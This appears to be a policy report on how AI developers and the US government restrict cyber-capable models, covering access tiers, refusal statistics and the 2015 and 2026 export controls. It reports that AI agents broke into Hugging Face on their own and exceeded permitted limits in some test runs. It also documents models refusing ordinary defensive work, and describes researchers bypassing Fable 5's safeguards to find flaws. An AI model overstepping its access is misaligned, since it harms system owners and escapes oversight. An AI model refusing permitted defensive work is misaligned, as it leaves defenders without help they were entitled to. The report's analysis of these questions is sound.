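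Monitoring becomes more important as a program grows. Suppose that each approved organization has a one in 1,000 chance of employing a criminal or losing an account to one, and that these chances are independent. For *n* organizations:

chance of at least one such case = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each organization had a one in 1,000 chance of misusing its access, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 5 percent among 50 organizations, roughly Glasswing's size at launch. It would be about 86 percent among 2,000, the number of organizations and workspaces that OpenAI had approved by September. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, but any developer that admits thousands of defenders should expect some misuse and prepare to catch it, while a developer with a few dozen partners can reasonably hope to avoid it.

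Verifying users also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a malicious customer telling them to. In OpenAI's own tests, run without the safety instructions it adds for customers, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its permitted limits in 0.07 percent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. But an agent may take many thousands of actions for a vetted customer, so even a low rate can lead to incidents. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, argues that customers have to enforce the limits in their own networks by monitoring the agent and restricting what it can reach.

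### What approval changes

OpenAI built an internal test of how often its models respond to advanced security requests, such as requests to combine several exploits, get past a login or turn an ordinary account into one with full control:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
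| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue made almost no difference here. It removes the screening software, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also trained to refuse these requests, and it still does. A researcher who needs working exploits therefore gets very little from Blue. Some security researchers complain that its limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

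OpenAI chose requests that are unusually useful to attackers, so the 2 percent does not estimate how often it refuses defenders in general. One published example is a request for a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and decrypts the browser's cookies. A penetration tester might have a good reason to ask for this tool, but a thief could also use it.

Blue may be enough for finding flaws. OpenAI says Blue supports vulnerability discovery, code review and testing of patches. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in another internal test, which required models to find vulnerabilities in a program, demonstrate them and write a good report. OpenAI attributes this to the security model's shorter and less detailed reports. Infosecurity Magazine's statement that GPT-5.6-Cyber won every test is therefore wrong. The photo library's volunteer would probably lose little by staying at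 Blue unless they needed to prove how serious a flaw was.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multistage attack, and made five attempts at each challenge under each level of access. Without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model succeeded in 34, or 68 percent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the success rate with no safeguards as 67.6 percent.

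On this test, a Red Team user has nearly all of the model's capability, and Anthropic's protection against misuse consists of choosing that user well and monitoring them. The Defense Access safeguards stopped 46 simulated attacks, as a defensive tier should, but four complete attacks got through. This result is harder to interpret because every challenge was an attack, so the test can't measure how often the same safeguards would interrupt someone analyzing malware or checking a crash.

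Anthropic and OpenAI both leave much vulnerability discovery open to everyone. Anthropic says people can use its generally available models without approval to review code, patch known problems and find vulnerabilities in source code they own. Ordinary users of OpenAI's Astra can get help with secure code review but not with creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. If vulnerability discovery triggered a verification requirement, both companies would have to vet every programmer who wanted to look for a missing length check, as well as the security specialists they vet now.

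### Refusals of ordinary defensive work

Safeguards sometimes block work that the developer's policy allows. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they controlled. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it from making the fix. Anthropic describes this kind of work as permitted without approval. The engineer had also run into trouble when trying to learn whether published attack code would work against their own services. That work is closer to exploitation and so more likely to require approval.

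*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) gives better evidence of how common this is than one angry blog post. In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, students defend live computer systems while professional testers attack them. Campbell, of Scale Labs, studied 2,390 exchanges in which these students asked AI models for help. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests outright and gave useless answers to some others. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening a system, 34.3 percent about analyzing malware, 22.7 percent about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9 percent about responding to an incident, but none about reading logs.

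The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse if a request contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", even when the student had explained that they were defending the system. Safeguards that react to vocabulary would be expected to do this, since attackers and defenders use the same terms. The study came out in March 2026, before the newest models and the larger access programs, so current refusal rates could be quite different. It is still a much better guide than OpenAI's 2 percent figure to how much refusals hinder ordinary defenders, because the requests came from people doing defensive work under pressure.

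Refusals do the most harm during an attack. Intruders who broke into the open programming platform OpenCode in 2026 obtained keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services and, according to OpenCode's Dax Raad, kept attacking for two days. AI models helped the staff investigate at first, but then refused because the suspicious code they were asked to analyze triggered their safeguards. OpenCode had to get special access from OpenAI to continue, according to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), which relays an Axios report. Goller mentions a similar problem at Hugging Face, whose staff could not use the leading models during the July break-in, and thinks Daybreak Blue solves it.

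Defense Access can provide a less restricted model in an emergency only to organizations that have already joined. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, which is quick for an identity check, but the whole attack on OpenCode took the same amount of time. The smallest organizations are the least likely to have thought of applying beforehand.

Professional researchers also complain that the safeguards are unpredictable. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes a July TechCrunch report in which people in the industry describe getting a full answer one day and a refusal the next, even after verification. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said it is difficult to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. An employee of a smartphone component maker that had not joined an access program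 said the model stopped as soon as it recognized a security task.

Some researchers are less troubled by the restrictions because they look for vulnerabilities themselves and use AI to explain unfamiliar code or write small tools. Antipov concludes that the dispute is mostly about how precisely developers apply the restrictions, since few of the critics want them removed altogether.

Developers concede part of the complaint. Anthropic warns even approved users that its safeguards may block permitted work while it refines them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports an exchange between an OpenAI customer and Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at the company. The customer reported losing an account for using OpenAI's programming tool to examine Samsung televisions. That report is unconfirmed. Gogineni replied that nobody should lose an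 account just for taking a device's software apart, that the blocks were largely accidental, and that the company was fixing the problem.

### Defenders who can't get in

Independent maintainers are eligible for more than they were in the spring. Defense Access is open to individuals and includes Anthropic's Mythos models, though people on the cheapest paid plan have to buy extra credits to use them. Some maintainers still have reasons not to apply. The techtipsy engineer objected to handing over a passport and to letting Anthropic keep data that might include trade secrets. Security researchers also worry about leaks, because their requests may describe an unfixed flaw that criminals could then use. A single unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, told TechCrunch that his colleagues mostly use the leading online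 models to work out how software functions, and prefer to search for flaws and write exploits on machines they control.

These objections conflict with the reason for keeping records. If Anthropic can't see what approved users do, a criminal who passes the identity check can work undetected. Anthropic's plan to let companies store the data themselves might ease the conflict for large firms, but it is unlikely to help individual volunteers.

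A professional security tester can have more difficulty getting access than a maintainer. Anthropic doesn't accept individuals for Red Team Access. A small firm without accreditation or recent credit for finding a vulnerability must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognized certificates, so a new consultancy with one very good tester would fail. These requirements screen out criminals who set up a company to get access, and it is hard to think of a rule that would do this without also hurting honest newcomers.

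Students have a similar problem. Help Net Security describes Defense Access as suitable for individual researchers "with a record of reporting vulnerabilities", and a student usually has no record yet. Universities can apply for their security teams, but that may not help someone learning on their own. If new researchers do their early work with weaker tools, they will also take longer to build the record they need to qualify.

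Defenders outside the US depend on American companies and, increasingly, on the American government. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with US officials, so a foreign power company needs another country's government to cooperate before it can get this tier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that in June a White House directive barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company responded by disabling both models for everyone. OpenAI has tried to reduce worries about this dependence through partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. These partnerships help the countries involved, but defenders in most of the world still have to apply in the ordinary way.

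### Subsidies and access to results

OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* argues that a few organizations should not have these abilities to themselves. The company's largest measure against unequal access is $1 billion in subsidies. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the program starts in the US, and the company intended to extend it to partner countries within weeks. It includes a trial with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies. The trial is meant to train a first group of defenders and help them act on what the models find.

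The training may matter as much as the discount. A water company with no security staff can't do much with a list of suspected flaws, and the trial is meant to help such organizations decide which to fix first. OpenAI says that after attacks on US water systems it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models, along with access and technical help. The recipients checked code and settings and tested repairs while the water kept running. OpenAI doesn't say how many repairs they made.

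Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to Glasswing and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organizations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of Claude credits, added in August, for patching widely used open-source projects and automating more of that work. Maintainers are short of people to check and repair flaws, and credits help only with the checking and repair that Claude can do.

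Developers can also share a model's results without letting people use the model directly. Anthropic argues that misuse is most likely when users can give the model any instruction, and that the risk is much lower when they receive only a patch or an alert. With its Claude Security tool, a business customer chooses some of its own code, Mythos 5 scans it, and the customer gets a list of vulnerabilities with severity ratings and suggested fixes. The customer can't tell Mythos 5 to write an exploit, and a person has to approve each patch.

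OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 products and services based on its security models, which can reach defenders who would never apply to Daybreak. Anthropic is stricter about such products. It accepts applications for services in which a firm's own staff run the model and hand over finished work, and for products whose customers can't direct the model. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own instructions.

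This approach suits a trigger based on exploitation much better than one based on discovery. A scanner that lists flaws but won't write exploits lacks the ability that the exploitation trigger covers, whereas under a discovery trigger the list itself is the hazard. Ownership is also hard to establish for open-source code, because anyone can copy the photo library into a private project, scan it, and learn of the missing length check at the same time as the volunteer, or before. Limiting the tool to paying business customers reduces this risk, since an attacker would have to pose as one, but it also excludes the volunteer.

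### How long the restriction keeps attackers behind

These checks don't stop an attacker who can get an equally good model elsewhere. In June Anthropic expected models with Mythos-level hacking abilities to become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. Brockman's estimate for open-weight models was a few months.

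Judging by the ExploitGym results, an attacker with the open-weight model GLM-5.1 was far behind Glasswing's partners, who had Mythos Preview, but not far behind paying customers who used Claude Opus 4.7. A later version, GLM-5.3, is good enough for some security work. Matt Brown, a consultant who tests connected devices, used it to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. He said that overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to buy hardware and use other models. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, also thinks that the restrictions push law-abiding researchers toward Chinese open-weight models such as the GLM family. Brown's success shows that GLM-5.3 can help someone understand an ordinary household device, which would be enough for many attackers, but it does not show that the model could defeat a well-protected browser.

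A defender's head start depends on when they get access. If Anthropic's June estimate is right, similar models will spread between December 2026 and June 2027. A company that received Mythos Preview in April would have had eight to 14 months to use it before many attackers could. A maintainer who had to wait for the merged program in October would have two to eight months. Some maintainers had other options in the meantime. Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply for access as early as April, and weaker models can also find flaws.

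Six months is useful to a company that repairs its own code, as Mozilla does, but much less useful for open-source software. At their recent pace, maintainers would fix roughly 590 flaws in that time from those Anthropic has reported, or 13 percent of the November backlog. If they chose the most dangerous ones, those repairs could still prevent many attacks, and a patch keeps protecting its users after attackers catch up.

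Excluding a defender from the strong model also does more harm once attackers have it. Take the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, in which users patch 60 percent of what the defender finds. While attackers lack the model, 9 flaws are exposed if the defender has it and 14 if the defender doesn't, so exclusion exposes 5 more. When attackers have it too, the figures are 41 and 63, a difference of 22. A developer that begins with a small group of defenders therefore has to widen access early enough for the new defenders to find and repair flaws before comparable open-weight models arrive.

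## How two government controls affected defensive research

Two government controls are evidence of how restricting hacking tools affects defenders. In 2013 a group of countries agreed to control exports of tools connected with "intrusion software", and the first draft of the US rule covered so much defensive work that the government dropped it. In June 2026 the US barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both off for everyone, and no outside defender regained access to either for two weeks.

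### A control aimed at surveillance companies

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member controls exports of the listed items under its own laws. An export control requires a seller to get a government license but doesn't ban the sale outright.

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the 2013 control to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France persuaded the other members to add intrusion software to the list. They defined it as software that avoids monitoring tools or defeats protective measures, and that also either extracts data or changes a program's normal path so that it runs instructions from outside. An exploit that got past the phone's defenses and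 ran the sender's commands would meet this definition, but a photo that only crashed the photo library would not.

The control applied to systems and programs specially designed to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing intrusion software, but not to intrusion software itself. The drafters had in mind the kits that companies such as Hacking Team sold to police and intelligence agencies. Just Security warned that the wording did not clearly separate these kits from vulnerability information or from programs that update themselves.

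The definition describes something close to an exploit, so finding a flaw was not enough to meet it. The control still affected people who look for flaws, because some of them use exploits in their work and because writing an exploit requires knowledge of the flaw.

### The 2015 US draft

In May 2015, the US Commerce Department published its version of the control on surveillance kits, which also covered a good deal of vulnerability research. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, wrote in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) that the controlled systems included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to identify vulnerabilities. The controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices."

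Exporters would have needed a license to ship to any country except Canada, with almost none of the usual exceptions. The bureau proposed to favor applications for sales to US subsidiaries, to business partners in certain allied countries and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It would have applied a presumption of denial to any item with zero-day exploit capabilities. Applicants might also have had to provide source code.

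The bureau estimated that its application form would take 58 minutes to complete, not counting the wait for a decision. A delay of weeks could let attackers find a flaw before someone could report it. The bureau said it did not know what impact the rule would have and asked whether it would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

Security companies and researchers answered that it would. The security vendors Symantec and FireEye objected that their products, like intrusion software, "hook" into a running system and change its code. Hinck adds that the control on technology would have covered demonstration exploits and programs that generate them automatically. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) lists other defensive products that seemed to fall within the draft, including antivirus programs that update themselves, because an update makes a computer run instructions from outside. The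 Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) gives the example of Metasploit, a common penetration-testing tool that could have needed an export license.

These objections all arose because the definition described what a program does, and defensive programs often do the same things as hostile ones, but with the consent of the computer's owner. The drafters had seen part of the problem and excluded debuggers and some other tools by name, but these exclusions covered only the tools they had thought of.

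The bureau tried to clarify the draft with 32 answers to common questions, but these provoked more objections. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) reports hundreds of public comments. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the industry that the US would try to have the control removed.

The draft never took effect, so the objections are predictions, and nobody could measure how much research it would have stopped. The companies also had an interest in selling abroad without licenses. But human rights and internet freedom groups opposed the draft even though they had reasons to want limits on surveillance software, so the complaints are hard to dismiss as commercial.

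### Exemptions by purpose

The US failed to get the control narrowed in December 2016, because Wassenaar decisions need every member's agreement, but it succeeded a year later. The old wording broadly covered software that operates or communicates with intrusion software. The members replaced that wording with "command and control" and excepted updates that a system's owner has authorized. They also exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

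Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who advised the US delegation, wrote in a commentary for The Hill that the aim was to prevent unintended consequences, especially any that would disrupt internet defenses. CyberScoop reported, citing her, that researchers doing this work would no longer have to worry about licenses when sharing their tools abroad. The exemptions in the 2017 text were narrower than that, covering technology but not the controlled programs. Hinck also pointed out that the definition of intrusion software was as broad as before, so a defensive tool with some other purpose could still need a license.

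The exemption for vulnerability disclosure applies only when the recipient is responsible for repairing the flaw or coordinating the repair, and the purpose of the exchange is to resolve it. The exemption for incident response has the same structure but covers information about an attack. An American who found the missing length check could therefore send a volunteer maintainer in another country a full account of how an attacker might exploit it, but sending the same account privately to a friend who collects exploits would not qualify.

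### The US rule since 2022

The US published a new rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement (Federal Register, 2021). The Bureau of Industry and Security postponed the rule's start from January to March 7, 2022 (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception*, 2022). The bureau made final adjustments that May, after another round of comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Information Security Controls*, 2022).

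The new rule's license exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, covers the tools that the Wassenaar exemptions left out. The table simplifies the explanation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022). "Listed countries" are countries the US treats as security risks, such as China.

| Who receives the controlled tool | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| A US company's subsidiary, a bank, an insurer or a hospital | Yes, outside embargoed countries |
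| Another private recipient in most countries | Yes |
| Another private recipient in certain listed countries | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| A government body of a listed country | Generally no, even for vulnerability disclosure |
| Anyone in an embargoed country | No |

The exception never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. It therefore takes into account the owner's consent, which the 2013 definition had left out.

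The bureau also states that the control does not cover exploits themselves and that "information pertaining to the discovery of a vulnerability is also not controlled." The control also excludes published software and research. Discovering a vulnerability therefore does not trigger the current US rule, although the 2015 draft came close to setting such a trigger.

The exemptions still take work to apply. The bureau gives the example of a security specialist who trains a foreign company's incident response staff in one of the listed countries. The training needs no license unless the company also invites a few government officials. DLA Piper called the exception "highly fact-specific" and thought this would limit its use. Without a large security company's access to lawyers, a lone researcher may decide it is safest to share less.

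### Eighteen days in June 2026

The US restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 far more quickly. They share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against cybersecurity misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
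| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a license for any foreigner's access, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| June 26 | The department lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the requirement in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It covered every foreign national, wherever they were, including Anthropic's employees in the US. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off Americans too. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) reports running a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

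Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which made early government access to new models voluntary. Lutnick relied on two other powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a particular company that it needs a license because foreign military intelligence might obtain an item.

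Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers both the control on a model and its worldwide reach unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also called this use of export law unprecedented. The department had long held that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. Under its 2022 guidance, penetration testers need no license to run such software from a US server for a foreign client. A foreigner who uses Fable 5 on an American server seems to be in much the same position. A customer with employees in Canada sued, partly because it said the department had exceeded its powers.

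### What each side gave as the reason

The government put very little on the record. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, states that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the same letter, states that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named the legal ground without giving the facts behind it. A department spokesperson declined to comment.

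Anthropic gives a more specific reason in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On the day of the order, the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws Anthropic had seen few, minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them too.

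Anthropic's later account is more detailed and slightly less favorable to the company. In its first statement, Anthropic did not mention that Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

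Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and it published neither the Amazon report nor its own test results. But it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, either of which could have contradicted it. Its tests are good evidence that these flaws gave an attacker little new, but weaker evidence about what else the researchers might have got from Fable 5 if they had kept going.

Other claims come from unnamed sources. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives the administration's version, in which Amazon raised its concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Each claim helps the side it came from. If the administration's version is right, the order looks more like a last resort. Four members of Congress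 raised this issue in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), asking whether the department had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily and how long it had waited.

Earlier in 2026, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist because the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nothing on the public record shows that this dispute caused the June order, but it makes the order weaker evidence of how a government would treat another developer.

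### What defenders lost

*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and institutions were due to regain access to Mythos 5 on June 26. They had been without it for 14 days, and Fable 5's users waited 19 days. Glasswing's foreign partners also lost Mythos 5, and on June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to restore their access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the first organizations to get the model back were all American. Axios described allied countries' cyber capabilities as "stunted" by the loss.

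No public source counts the repairs the suspension delayed or the attacks it made possible. The damage was probably modest for most defenders. Glasswing's partners had received Mythos 5 only three days before the suspension, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Open-source maintainers already had a backlog of reports, so two weeks with fewer new ones would have made little difference to them. A company checking its own code with Mythos 5 would have lost more, since it could have fixed what the model found.

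More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The lack of any date for the models' return may have worried them more than the two weeks themselves. Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement until further notice, and a hospital or bank can't plan its security work around a tool that may become unavailable within hours.

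The benefit of the suspension was that attackers lost Fable 5 too. The security company Malwarebytes thought, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (2026), that removing such a model would make finding complex flaws harder for less well-equipped criminals "only by so much", because they have other models. It added that most criminals care more about turning a flaw into a usable exploit. It also thought that Fable 5 belonged under the same restrictions as Mythos 5 if its safeguards were easy to defeat, so it was not simply taking Anthropic's side.

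### The terms of return

Lutnick's letter of June 26 removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use the model again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to reconsider the whole arrangement. He wrote that suitable safeguards were now in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards for its releases. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

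Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the behavior in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes how users complained in the following days that the model had become more restrictive about coding. The order thus continued to hinder programmers after the government lifted it, though Anthropic promised to reduce the number of mistaken blocks.

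Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious ways around those safeguards, and computing power for government tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a scale for how serious such a finding is. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the finding takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
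- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could learn of it

According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. A scale that developers write for themselves needs an outside check, but its first criterion covers whether the ability was unique to this model, which the members of Congress also wanted to know.

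When the controls ended, Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Although the June 2 executive order took a voluntary approach, approval had become a condition of release for at least Fable 5.

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same treatment. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, a few weeks before wider release. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the government approved the partners. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked out a repeatable process with the administration.

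### How far the order was a discovery trigger

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the event that led to the order was mostly vulnerability discovery. The model had identified known flaws and written one demonstration that much weaker models could also write. Malwarebytes relayed reports that officials feared adversaries would use the two models to discover vulnerabilities, which fits this account. As a result of the order, nobody outside Anthropic could use the model at all.

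If the department had consistently restricted models for discovering vulnerabilities, it would also have restricted Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, but it did not. It said it was concerned that foreign military intelligence might obtain the restricted models, and Mythos 5 can exploit flaws as well as find them. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so it was unclear how much of Mythos 5's ability an intruder could reach through any gap in them. Officials most plausibly feared exploitation and took the discovery of a few flaws as a sign that the safeguards might not prevent it.

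That reading explains the order on Fable 5 better than the order on Mythos 5. Anthropic designed Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards and relied on its choice of partners instead. The Amazon finding gave no new reason to distrust those partners. The department may have worried about the foreign organizations among them, but it also cut off the American ones, at least in effect.

Anthropic's own safeguards had restricted discovery from the start. Fable 5's classifiers blocked requests to find security vulnerabilities, which the company classed as ambiguous because the person asking might be a defender or an attacker. This is close to a discovery trigger with a mild consequence. A volunteer who asked Fable 5 to look for missing length checks might get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, which can find simple flaws, according to Anthropic's evidence.

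### Exemptions, speed and proportion

Wassenaar's members took four years to add exemptions for defenders, and the US took another four to put them into force. The June order had its first exemption after 14 days, but the slower process produced a general rule that protects people the government has never heard of. Under the 2022 rule, an American can send a vulnerability report to the photo library's volunteer, who does not have to be on any list and would not have been among the organizations Lutnick chose.

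A list of approved organizations has advantages in an emergency because those organizations know they are covered, while a purpose exemption requires each exporter to work out whether it applies. This would be especially hard for a model's developer, which would have to know what each user intends to do with an answer. The developer could ask approved organizations to declare their intended uses in advance, as verified-access programs already do, and then check the records for misuse.

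By June 2026, the department had defined vulnerability disclosure in its regulations and had a set of favored recipients, such as banks and hospitals. It could have exempted Glasswing's partners on that basis on the first day. This would not have helped Fable 5's ordinary users, whose purposes nobody had checked, but it would have let the defenders for whom Anthropic had released Mythos 5 keep using it.

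There is a reasonable case for acting first and refining the order later. Officials had a report of a weakness in a very capable, widely available model that was three days old, and they could not be sure how far the weakness went. If they had waited, an attacker could have used the model to find a software flaw and would still have known about it after a suspension. If the department believed that Anthropic was not taking the report seriously, a short suspension was a way to make it do so. Anthropic agrees that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

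The order's scope is harder to defend than its speed. The department could have required a license only for users in the countries it had named, or limited the order to Fable 5 until Anthropic had fixed the safeguards. Within days, Anthropic could show that freely available models did the same work, which meant the suspension was protecting against an ability that attackers already had. Fable 5 still stayed off for almost three weeks.

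### Federal rules after the order

The Commerce Department's next large rule in this area, on computing power, took effect on November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it controls advanced chips bound for data centers that sell large amounts of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The department thus addressed remote access by controlling the chips, and left open whether remote use of a model is itself an export. It will accept comments until January 19, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

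The November rule also removed the one general US export control on AI models. The Biden administration had created it in January 2025 to cover the most advanced models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), it applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computer operations and exempted those whose weights anyone could download. A model's skill at finding or exploiting flaws did not affect whether the control applied. The Trump administration had never enforced it.

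The federal government appears to have issued no general rule on models that find vulnerabilities by early December 2026. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies until August to set up a formal process for assessing models' cyber abilities, but developers don't have to take part. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could publish the technical characteristics that concern it, so that every developer would know the limit. Until it does, or a court rules that it lacks the power, the department can send another developer a letter like the one Anthropic received without first saying which model capabilities would prompt one.
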